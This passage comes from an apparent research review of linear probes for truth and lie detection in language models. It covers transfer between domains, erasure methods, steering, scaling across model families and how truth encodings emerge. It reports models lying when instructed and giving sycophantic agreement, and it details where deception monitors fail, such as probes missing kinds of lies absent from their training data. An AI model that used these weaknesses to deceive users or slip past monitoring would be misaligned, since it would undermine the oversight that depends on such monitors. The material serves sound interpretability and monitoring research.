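The probe trained on all the data ranks true claims as more honest than false ones in the five truth types, but ranks false claims as more honest after the instruction to pretend, so it can't be a detector of factual truth. Giving the instruction its own weight wouldn't produce this reversal, because the instruction is the same for every statement in the inverted set and would shift all their scores equally. The probe needs some feature that itself reverses after the instruction.

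Compliance with the user's request, the confound from the persona tests, could explain some of the joint probe's high scores. In four of the truth sets, each claim follows the request "Please tell me a fact", so the true claim complies. When the model is instructed to pretend, the false claim complies. But compliance wouldn't separate sycophantic replies from honest ones, since the model goes along with the user in both. The joint probe may therefore have found one broad notion, such as whether a reply misleads the user, or it may add up several narrower features. Its high scores are consistent with either explanation.

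### Measuring similarity between probes

Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare probes. They use a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\, \Sigma_{\text{test}}\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\, \Sigma_{\text{test}}\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\, \Sigma_{\text{test}}\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the probe from the training dataset, $w_B$ is the probe from the test dataset, and $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the covariance of the test activations. The activations in the 70B model have 8,192 entries, but nearly all their variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weight along a direction barely affects its scores if activations barely vary along it. Ordinary cosine still counts that weight in full, while the Mahalanobis version scales it by the variance along that direction.

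A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose activations have two independent entries, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\frac{100 - 1}{100 + 1} \approx 0.98$$

The probes disagree only about the second entry, which hardly changes from one statement to the next, so they give nearly the same scores.

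Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit on the cosine accounts for.

The near-perfect fit is less remarkable than it looks. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since the formula divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations. The probe trained on the test dataset is almost always right on that dataset, so its scores are a close substitute for the labels. A transferred probe whose scores correlate with those scores will therefore have a high AUROC. Ying and colleagues' simulations support this reading, since they still found an $R^2$ of at least 0.957 with artificial data and no language model. The measure also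 can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that domain.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports correlations between the scores of probes for different types of deception in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The correlations were positive for some pairs of probes, close to zero for others and negative for the rest, so one probe can score a reply as deceptive while another scores it as honest.

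The comparison of the two cosines weakens the geometric half of Azizian and colleagues' argument, because two probes at right angles may still agree on almost every example. It doesn't weaken their evidence that probes fail to transfer, because they measured those failures directly from the probes' accuracy, which doesn't depend on how angles are measured.

### Erasing directions

If some directions are general and others specific, removing the general ones should leave probes that work on a single domain. Ying and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call Stratified INLP, after an earlier method named iterative nullspace projection. They train a probe on all domains, scale its weight vector to length 1 to get $v$, and remove that direction from every activation:

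$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on the insider-trading examples. The next four, all at right angles to it and to each other, were also accurate across domains. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on each domain separately. Most of these new probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the rest.

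So even the general information doesn't lie along one direction. But the model may not have five general features, because a logistic-regression direction can differ from the direction in which truth moves the activation, as in the example with familiar and obscure cities. Removing the logistic-regression direction then leaves part of the truth direction behind, and the next probe can find it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't erase information cleanly, but they use it because it produces several accurate directions.

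For a cleaner test, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a formula that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, but probes for the other types were still nearly perfect on their own data. If all the types depended on a single direction, erasing one would have reduced the other probes to chance too. The retrained probes transferred to some domains but not others, depending on which type had been erased. The researchers then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these scores, and subspaces shared by three to six domains received most of the weight.

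This is the best evidence that specific directions exist, but it is less clear whether they represent specific kinds of truth. A direction that works for only one dataset could represent a narrow kind of truth or some accidental difference between that dataset's true and false claims. The same two explanations are possible for the city probe that still worked after Bürger and colleagues removed both their directions.

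### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues next tested which directions affect what a model says. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 short factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of a direction to the output of layer 15's neural network and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

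The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but increased the wrong answer's probability more. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions are useful for monitoring, while controlling behaviour requires specific ones.

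Effects this small are weak evidence about control. A change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one, which rarely changes the answer a model gives. The test also favours directions trained on facts, because all the questions are factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so specificity alone does not make a direction useful for control. A fairer comparison would also test whether the sycophancy direction is best at reducing sycophancy. The directions come from logistic regression, which in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama-2-13B changed answers much less than difference-in-means did.

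### What failed transfer shows

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists. A probe uses whatever best separates its training data, so it may rely on a strong feature specific to that data and give little weight to a weaker shared one.

In an invented example, each domain has its own feature, which truth moves by 3 units up or down, and all entries have independent noise of variance 1. One hypothetical model also has a shared feature, which truth moves by 1 unit in every domain, and the other has no shared feature. The table gives the AUROC of difference-in-means probes.

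| Training data | Test data | Shared feature | No shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | Domain A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain A | Domain B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Domains A and B | Domains A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domains A and B | Domain C | 0.73 | 0.50 |

In the first model, the shared feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.92 on any domain. The probe from domain A reaches only 0.67 on domain B, because most of its weight is on A's own feature, which is noise in B. A researcher who saw 0.67 might conclude that the two domains have little in common.

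The same reasoning applies to one of Azizian and colleagues' tests, in which the best weighted sum of the probes from six tasks did worse on the seventh than that task's own probe. This would happen in both hypothetical models, because a new domain always has a feature of its own that the other probes lack. The test shows that each task has something specific, but it doesn't rule out that the tasks also share something.

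Comparing a probe with a refitted one can be similarly misleading, because the refitted probe may point in a new direction even if the original still works. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends scoring one frozen direction in every condition, and reporting its scores alongside those of the refitted probes, before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

Sycophancy may be a real case where failure depends on the data. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained probes to detect whether a user's stated belief was wrong and tested them on plain true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey suggests that Ying and colleagues' logistic-regression probes picked up features specific to each task, while differences in means capture what the tasks share. But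 the probes behind Pandey's own scores also used logistic regression, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

A difference in the examples seems more likely to explain the gap. Pandey included every question, whether or not the model would give in to the user, and read the activation before the model replied. Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model did give in, which are disproportionately cases where it was unsure. Any internal signal that the user is wrong would probably be weakest in these cases. A sycophancy monitor would have to work on them, so Pandey's higher scores are less encouraging for monitoring than they first appear.

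### What joint training and held-out domains show

The third row of the table shows the opposite mistake. A probe trained on both domains is perfect on both, even in the model with no shared feature, because it adds the two separate features together. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes. Separate features would produce this result, but a shared feature could too.

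It is also easy for some direction to suit every training domain. Write $\delta_i$ for the average difference between true and false activations in domain $i$. Ying and colleagues have ten datasets and 8,192 weights to choose. Unless one of the ten differences is a combination of the others, some $w$ always satisfies

$$w \cdot \delta_i = 1 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 10$$

The probe is then accurate if noise along $w$ is small enough. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what it encodes, so they would count a patchwork direction as domain-general if it works in every domain. Their disagreement with Azizian and colleagues on this point is partly about definitions. A vector that fits ten datasets is not enough to show that the model itself has a common feature for truth.

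Testing on a held-out domain provides that further evidence, because a patchwork has no weight on the feature of a domain it wasn't trained on. In the last row of the table, the two hypothetical models differ, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the one with a shared feature and 0.50 for the one without. Adding training domains helps the first model, because each domain adds the same shared feature but a different local one, so the local ones partly average out. Its AUROC on a new domain rises to 0.81 with six training domains and 0.90 with 41. Without a shared feature, the AUROC stays at 0.50 however many domains are added. Liu and colleagues' results look more like those of the model with a shared feature, since accuracy on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks and hardly depended on the number of examples. Azizian and colleagues may have seen worse transfer partly because they had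 only six training tasks, and partly because they probed the model's own answers rather than answers supplied to it.

Even when a probe succeeds on a held-out domain, researchers still need to check whether the domains share wording. In *Rift* (2026), probes for instructed lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But all three topics used the same template for lying, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this template, which has nothing to do with truth.

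Ying and colleagues report results for the joint probe only on domains in its training data. Their closest test to holding out sycophancy used probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, which reached an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophancy in the 70B model and did better in the base version. A more informative experiment would train on nine of the ten datasets, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each dataset. If the AUROC on sycophancy stayed near 0.6 even then, the joint probe's success there would have to come mostly from the sycophancy examples in its training data, and users could expect it to miss kinds of lies that were not in that data.

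## The same probe on different model families and sizes

The transfer tests so far moved a probe between datasets within one model. Researchers also repeat experiments across models, fitting a new probe to each model with the same data. If all the probes do well, a weighted sum of activations can recover the information in every model. This doesn't show that the models encode it alike, or that one model's probe would work on another, because each probe has its own weights. One model could mark truth mainly in the first entry of its activations and another in a mixture of hundreds of entries, and both probes could have an AUROC of 0.95.

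### Twenty models and a million labels

Wu and Wei ran a replication on 20 base models from five families, using their minimal pairs of true and false statements from Wikidata. Seven are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other 13 belong to Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 (a line of smaller models from Mistral AI). For each model, they trained probes with ten numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and repeated each run three times with different random draws. They tested every probe on the same 36,000 statements.

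The comparison covers two probe designs. The first is a logistic regression on the activation at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The second, CC++, comes from work by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues on monitoring deployed models. It reads all layers at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and uses the highest smoothed score for the whole text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

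Wu and Wei measure error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. With a million labels, the error of CC++ fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The seven points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which is the mark of a power law:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls with size. For Qwen2.5, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86.

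A second formula adds the number of labels, $D$:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As the number of labels grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches $E(N)$, the lowest that a model of that size can reach. The constant $B$, which is 3,400 for Qwen2.5, sets how many labels this takes. The error is halfway between 0.5 and $E(N)$ when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach its halfway point.

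Take Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.62 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels:

$$E(N) = 0.15 \times 7.62^{-0.22} \approx 0.096$$

$$\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}} = \frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400 + 10{,}000 \times 2.76} \approx 0.110$$

$$E(N, D) \approx 0.096 + 0.404 \times 0.110 \approx 0.140$$

The formula gives an AUROC of 0.86. The actual probe did somewhat worse. Its error fell below 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and below 0.15 at about 16,000, so at 10,000 labels it was between 0.15 and 0.20. The error stayed above 0.10 even with a million labels. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, the formula was typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

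The tendency for larger models to need fewer labels is also less consistent than the formula suggests. Qwen2.5-7B needed about 2,100 labels to get halfway, while the 3B model needed only about 1,000. The 32B model also needed more than the 14B model. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model (28 against 36), and the 32B model's activations are no wider than the 14B model's, so depth and width may matter as well as total size.

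Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to base models, although a deployed monitor would read a post-trained one. In their most useful test, they fitted the size law to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error at the next size up. Across six tasks, including truth, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error 72% of the time. Errors change slowly from one size to the next, so a fair baseline is to assume no change. In relative terms, the law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline. The law predicts errors only within one family, so a new family requires probing several sizes first.

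### How far the families differ

The size law fitted all five families, with different constants. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by the error factor in the table. The last column gives the error that the CC++ formula implies for a model with eight billion parameters. Both figures assume a million labels.

| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error factor, CC++ | Error factor, last-token probe | Fitted error at 8 billion |
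|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.086 |

Ministral-3's error falls least with each doubling in parameters, but at eight billion parameters its fitted error is lower than that of Qwen2.5 or OLMo-3. The gap with Qwen2.5 shrinks from about 0.02 at three billion parameters to almost zero at 14 billion, so a comparison between two families depends on the size at which it is made.

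The OLMo-3 factor was fitted to only two models. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so this result can't show whether OLMo-3 follows a power law. Wu and Wei tested how much the number of models matters by fitting the law to short runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. With two sizes, the factor ranged from 0.67 to 1.06, where a factor above 1 means the error rises with size. With three, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. It settled near the value for all seven sizes only when a run contained four sizes and the largest was about ten times the smallest. OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 could therefore behave exactly like Qwen2.5 and still produce their CC++ factors. The factors for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 fall outside the range Qwen2.5 produced over comparable spans, so they are better evidence of a real difference.

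The steepness also varies by task within a family. When the task was to judge whether content violates a given policy, Gemma-4's error fell by only about 3% per doubling, the flattest line in the study. Generations of one brand differ a good deal too. Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on three small models from the older Qwen1.5 generation and got errors between 0.14 and 0.29, higher than any other family at a similar size, while Qwen3.5 had the lowest fitted error of the five main families at eight billion parameters.

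Replacing the last-token linear probe with a small neural network on the same layer had much the same effect in all 13 models tested from Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3. With a million labels, the network's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.004 lower than the linear probe's, depending on the network's width. In these models, a linear probe can extract about as much information about a statement's truth from one activation as a small network can.

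### Four models and their own lies

Wu and Wei did not test Llama, the family used in much of the research on truth directions. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared lie detection in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used three to five datasets per model from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that these four models wrote.

Their main direction is a difference in means fitted to role-play, without labelled lies. They had each model play 12 deceptive characters, such as a "coverup operator", and 13 honest ones, such as a "fact checker". They averaged the activations over each character's replies, then subtracted the honest characters' mean from the deceptive characters' mean. For comparison, they trained logistic regression probes on one dataset of lies at a time and tested them on the others. The table gives the average AUROC in transfer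 between datasets, at each model's middle layer.

| Model | Role-play direction | Probe trained on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.916 | 0.732 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.921 | 0.746 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct | 0.810 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.453 | 0.559 |

The role-play direction failed on Qwen. Size is probably not the reason, because Qwen and Llama have almost the same number of parameters. Al Zami and colleagues suspected that Qwen was not staying in character. A judge model had rated only 28% of its replies as fully in character, against 68 to 96% for the other three models. When they moved the role from the system prompt to the user's message and told Qwen to stay in character, the share rose to 69%, but the AUROC rose only to 0.469.

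Most of the shortfall came from one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Without that dataset, the improved role-play direction scored 0.674 on Qwen and the ordinary probes scored 0.608. The result on Qwen also depended on the layer. The direction stayed near chance through the first 71% of the layers and reached 0.852 at a later one, though Al Zami and colleagues found that layer only by looking through the results.

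They also tested whether a probe can tell lies from honest replies when the words are identical. The reply "I do not know the answer." is a lie only if the model can answer the question. They built a second direction from questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted reply after every question, so its wording couldn't separate the two groups.

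Even an arbitrary direction may score above an AUROC of 0.5 in this test, because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions and the direction may pick up differences in topic. Al Zami and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies and checked whether their own direction beat 97.5% of them. On Llama, that required an AUROC of 0.733, and their direction scored 0.793. It also passed clearly on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755), passed narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), and failed on Gemma (0.585 against 0.622). But the Gemma test contains only 34 lies, so chance alone could move the score by about 0.1 in either direction, and the result doesn't show whether the finding replicates on that model.

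Al Zami and five co-authors at BRAC University in Dhaka fixed the layers and the role-play data for the last three models before they looked at any results, and they report their failures prominently. This makes the study more credible than its modest scale suggests. But it tested only one model per family, so it can show that a finding doesn't replicate but not that the family is the reason. The test also differed across the four models, because each had to classify its own lies. A lower score may mean that a model's lies were subtler or that its datasets were harder.

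### A correctness probe that transferred only on Llama

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also found that model families differ in whether a probe can predict a correct answer before the model produces it. He trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be right. The models were the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B. The questions were a set of 784 that he compiled and 800-question samples from each of two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA.

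Kazei scored each probe by its margin, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. On Llama, the margin averaged 18.9 percentage points on new questions from the probe's own dataset and 15.2 points on another dataset without refitting. He calculated that the Llama probes kept 81% of their margin when transferred. The equivalent figures were −54% on Gemma and −14% on Qwen, so the transferred probes on those models did worse on average than always guessing the more common outcome.

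A misplaced cut-off can produce such negative margins even when the probe's direction is right. Suppose 80% of a model's answers on a new dataset are wrong, so that always guessing "wrong" is right 80% of the time. A probe might rank every correct answer above every wrong one but, with a cut-off from an easier dataset, predict "correct" for half of the questions. It would then misclassify 30% of the answers, for an accuracy of 70% and a margin of −10 points, even though its AUROC would be 1. Gemma's sharpest drops occurred on transfer to PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, so a misplaced cut-off could be part of the explanation. AUROCs for the same transfers would show whether it was.

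Refusals complicate the comparison further. A refusal counts as not correct, and on PopQA Llama refused 62.9% of the questions while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%. A probe on Llama could therefore do well by predicting refusals. Kazei checked this for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, by comparing them with classifiers that used only features of the question. On PopQA, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Llama's probe beat the best of these classifiers by 24.9 points, and by 20.8 points after he left out the refusals. Most of that advantage therefore comes from predicting whether an answer is right or wrong. The check doesn't cover the transferred probes, which may depend more on refusals, since a model is likely to refuse in much the same way on any dataset.

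The same comparison gave only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the gap. Kazei suspects post-training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. His explanation is plausible but untested, because family and post-training changed together in his comparison.

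Kazei worked alone, in a personal capacity, on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. No model in his study has more than about four billion parameters, and the Llama results on the public collections rest on one sample of 800 questions each. He didn't systematically check the reference answers to his own questions. A later automated audit, itself unchecked, flagged 22 of 400 answers as wrong or based on a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. He and Al Zami's group both disclose that Claude wrote much of their analysis code. The experiment should be repeated on larger models before the 81% is treated as established for Llama.

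The model families also rank differently across the three studies. Qwen did poorly in the two smaller studies, but Qwen3.5 had the lowest error in Wu and Wei's data. A probe transferred well on Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters but poorly on Gemma 2 with two billion. The studies differ in model generation, size and the property they probe for, and any of these could matter more than the model family.

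### Matching the layers

Models have different numbers of layers, so "layer 20" may be near the end of one model but only a quarter of the way through another. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, but this isn't always enough. In Al Zami and colleagues' results on Qwen, a direction that worked at a much later layer performed nearly its worst at the middle layer. Their role-play direction beat the single-dataset probes at all 16 depths on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen.

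A study that used only the last layer of each model would exaggerate how much probes improve with model size. Wu and Wei ran last-token probes with 100,000 labels on all layers of the seven Qwen2.5 models. In every model, the best layer was 64 to 80% of the way through. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but by only 0.018 in the largest.

Choosing the best layer separately for each model, without using the test data, is fairer if every model has the same number of candidate layers. Wu and Wei's last-token probes had eight candidate depths in Gemma-4 and five in the other families, which gives Gemma-4 a slight advantage. CC++ avoids this choice by using every layer, but it needs many labels to work well. On Qwen2.5-72B, with 32 labels, its AUROC was 0.28 lower than the last-token probe's, but with a million labels it was slightly higher. Comparisons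 between models at a single number of labels can therefore depend as much on the probe as on the model.

### Templates, tokens and parameter counts

Each model family has its own chat template, the format in which its post-trained models take conversations, so identical prompts are sometimes impossible. Gemma 2's template, for example, has no place for a system prompt. Wu and Wei put their statements into a chat template even for base models, and read the activation at the last token, which is part of the template and comes after the statement. A base model pretrained on more text in this format may handle it better, regardless of what it represents about truth. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction changes greatly when the prompt ends just before an answer, so the position of the token also matters.

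Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between families. Wu and Wei train CC++ on scores averaged over windows of 16 tokens, and a window covers more text if the tokenizer makes longer tokens. Tokenizers may also affect how easily a model can detect similar spellings, because they split names in different places. In statements about a person's given name, the answer often resembles the full name, as in one that gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as "Gen'ichi". A classifier that saw only the text of a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this relation, which Wu and Wei kept in the test set. They didn't measure the effect of tokenizers.

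Even a model's size can be defined in different ways, and the choice affects how the families compare. Wu and Wei count every loaded parameter, including the table that turns tokens into vectors. By this count, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 is 6.1 times the size of the smallest Gemma-4, E2B. That gives E2B about five billion parameters, although its name suggests two. Using the sizes in the names instead would change Gemma-4's error factor from 0.79 to roughly 0.86, and the family would look just like Qwen2.5.

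Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can be counted in two ways. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters in total and uses about three billion per token. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044. The law relating size to error in ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.028 for 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for three billion, so neither count predicts the measured error.

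### Knowing different facts

A probe can't find a judgement of truth that isn't encoded in the model's activations. Wu and Wei deliberately sampled people and places at all levels of fame, so their data includes many facts that each model hasn't learned. Larger models have presumably learned more of them.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts, and a probe scores statements about those facts perfectly and gives all others the same middling score. A random true statement and a random false one are then hard to rank only if the model knows neither fact, and in that case the probe is wrong half the time:

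$$E = \frac{(1-k)^2}{2}$$

A model that has learned 40% of the facts would have an error of 0.18, and one that has learned 67% would have an error of about 0.054. These values almost exactly match the errors at the two ends of the Qwen2.5 range. The whole fall in error could therefore come from larger models having learned more facts, with no change in how easily a probe can extract them. Differences between families could also come from how many of the facts each family learned from its training text.

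Researchers can separate what a model knows from what a probe can read by asking each model to judge the statements and comparing probes only on those that every model judges correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues' persona questions come close to this, because all three models had answered them correctly as an assistant. Even so, the probe trained on plain statements did much better on Gemma 3 than on Llama 3.3 or Gemma 4. Ignorance of the facts can't explain that gap, but differences in the replies might, since each model wrote its own. Filtering this way leaves mostly easy facts, on which a monitor is least likely to be needed.

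## How truth becomes decodable during pretraining

Researchers can track a probe's score across the checkpoints of a single training run and compare it with what the model recalls at each checkpoint. The score is certain to rise somewhat, because the model starts with random weights that contain no information about where Paris is. It is less obvious why a model that only learns to predict text should mark statements as true or false. Predicting "France" after "The city of Paris is in" requires the model to store a fact, but not to compute whether a sentence it has already read agrees with that fact.

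### A reason to track truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that this computation helps a model predict the text that follows. Under their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopaedia to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore give the second a higher probability. Nitish Joshi and colleagues had earlier explained truthfulness through "personas", but assumed that truthful and untruthful writers use different words. The newer hypothesis doesn't depend on this difference.

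To check that falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each mention of an event by whether it happened and how certain that is. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled as certain, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

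This is weak support for the hypothesis. The labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so in "The army did not attack the town", the attack counts as false even though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show clustering of denied events, not of false statements. The effect is also small, since a rough calculation from these figures suggests that knowing one event's label reduces the uncertainty about another's in the same article by only about 0.0003 bits. However, news articles probably contain few outright falsehoods, and the clustering could be much stronger on the open web.

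### One hidden bit

The researchers then built an artificial language in which truth is the only link between one statement and the next. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. The experiment used meaningless tokens, but if they were cities and countries, a sequence might read "Paris France Tokyo Japan".

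The data-generating program gives each sequence a hidden bit $T$, which is 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise. If $T = 1$, both attributes are correct. If $T = 0$, the program picks each attribute at random from the whole list, which might give "Paris Egypt Tokyo Peru". A random attribute is rarely correct, so a model that has learned the correct pairs can nearly always infer $T$ from the first pair.

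Suppose there are 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.5$. For the last token, a model that has stored every fact but doesn't use $T$ gives "Japan" a probability of about one half and spreads the other half evenly over the list, so each wrong country gets about 1/1,024. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, is about 1 bit on true sequences and 10 bits on false ones, or 5.5 bits on average. A model that infers $T$ gives "Japan" a probability of 1 after a true pair, and gives every country 1/512 after a false one. Its loss is 0 bits on true sequences and 9 bits on false ones, or 4.5 bits on average, so inferring $T$ lowers the average loss by about one bit.

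For a long list of attributes, the saving approaches the binary entropy of $\rho$:

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the uncertainty about $T$, and it adds to the loss of a model that ignores $T$ every time the model predicts the last token. The reduction in loss from using $T$ is largest at $\rho = 0.5$ and falls to 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$ and 0.01 bits at $\rho = 0.999$. Even at $\rho = 0.99$, the reduction is hundreds of times larger than the rough figure for the news articles.

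### Cancellation and normalization

An incentive to infer $T$ doesn't explain why a linear probe can read it, so Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. At each token, attention averages the vectors the layer computes for all the tokens so far and adds the average to that token's vector. A normalization step then scales the sum to length 1. The vector has separate entries for each token as an input and as a possible prediction.

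After training, the layer writes roughly the following for a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ stands for the "read" entries and $u$ for the "predict" entries. The function $g$ gives the correct attribute of a subject, $g^{-1}$ gives the subject to which an attribute belongs, and all four coefficients are positive. For "Paris", the layer adds to the entry for predicting France and subtracts from the entry for having read Paris. For "France", it does the reverse, so when the two occur together these terms cancel. In "Paris Egypt", the attribute belongs to a different subject, say Cairo, and the terms fall on four different entries, where nothing cancels. The squared length of what the two tokens write together, before averaging, is therefore greater for a false pair by

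$$2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

The next table shows this calculation at the second token, with all four coefficients set to 1. Averaging over two tokens halves everything the layer writes. The vector also has an entry of 1 for the token itself and another for its position in the sequence. The table leaves out what the layer writes about position, which can cancel in both cases.

| Pair | Written for the first token | Written for the second token | Squared length of the whole vector | Position entry before normalization | Position entry after |
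|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris France | −½ read Paris, +½ predict France | +½ read Paris, −½ predict France | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Paris Egypt | −½ read Paris, +½ predict France | +½ read Cairo, −½ predict Egypt | 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

Before normalization, the position entry is 1 for both true and false pairs, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Normalization divides every entry by the length of the vector, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for a true pair and $\sqrt{3}$ for a false one. The position entry becomes about 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe that uses only this entry, with a cut-off of 0.65, classifies every pair correctly.

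Before normalization, no linear probe could separate the true pairs "Paris France" and "Cairo Egypt" from the false pairs "Paris Egypt" and "Cairo France". At that stage, each pair's vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the first token and a part that depends only on the second, so the vectors for the two true pairs add up to the same total as those for the two false ones. Any weighted sum therefore gives the true pairs the same combined score as the false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

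The model uses the same difference in length to predict the last token. After a true pair, the vector at the second subject is shorter, so normalization enlarges its entries and makes the prediction sharper. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the second subject's correct attribute then scores above all others. After a false pair, it ties for first place with the first subject's correct attribute. For example, Japan and France tie after "Paris Egypt Tokyo".

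This mechanism detects whether two tokens belong together, and the artificial language has no word for "not", so it explains the association feature from the earlier negation experiments. The theory doesn't explain how a model combines a match with a negation, which the model must do to have a direction that works on both affirmative and negated sentences. It also equates truth with the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true.

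### Memorization first, truth later

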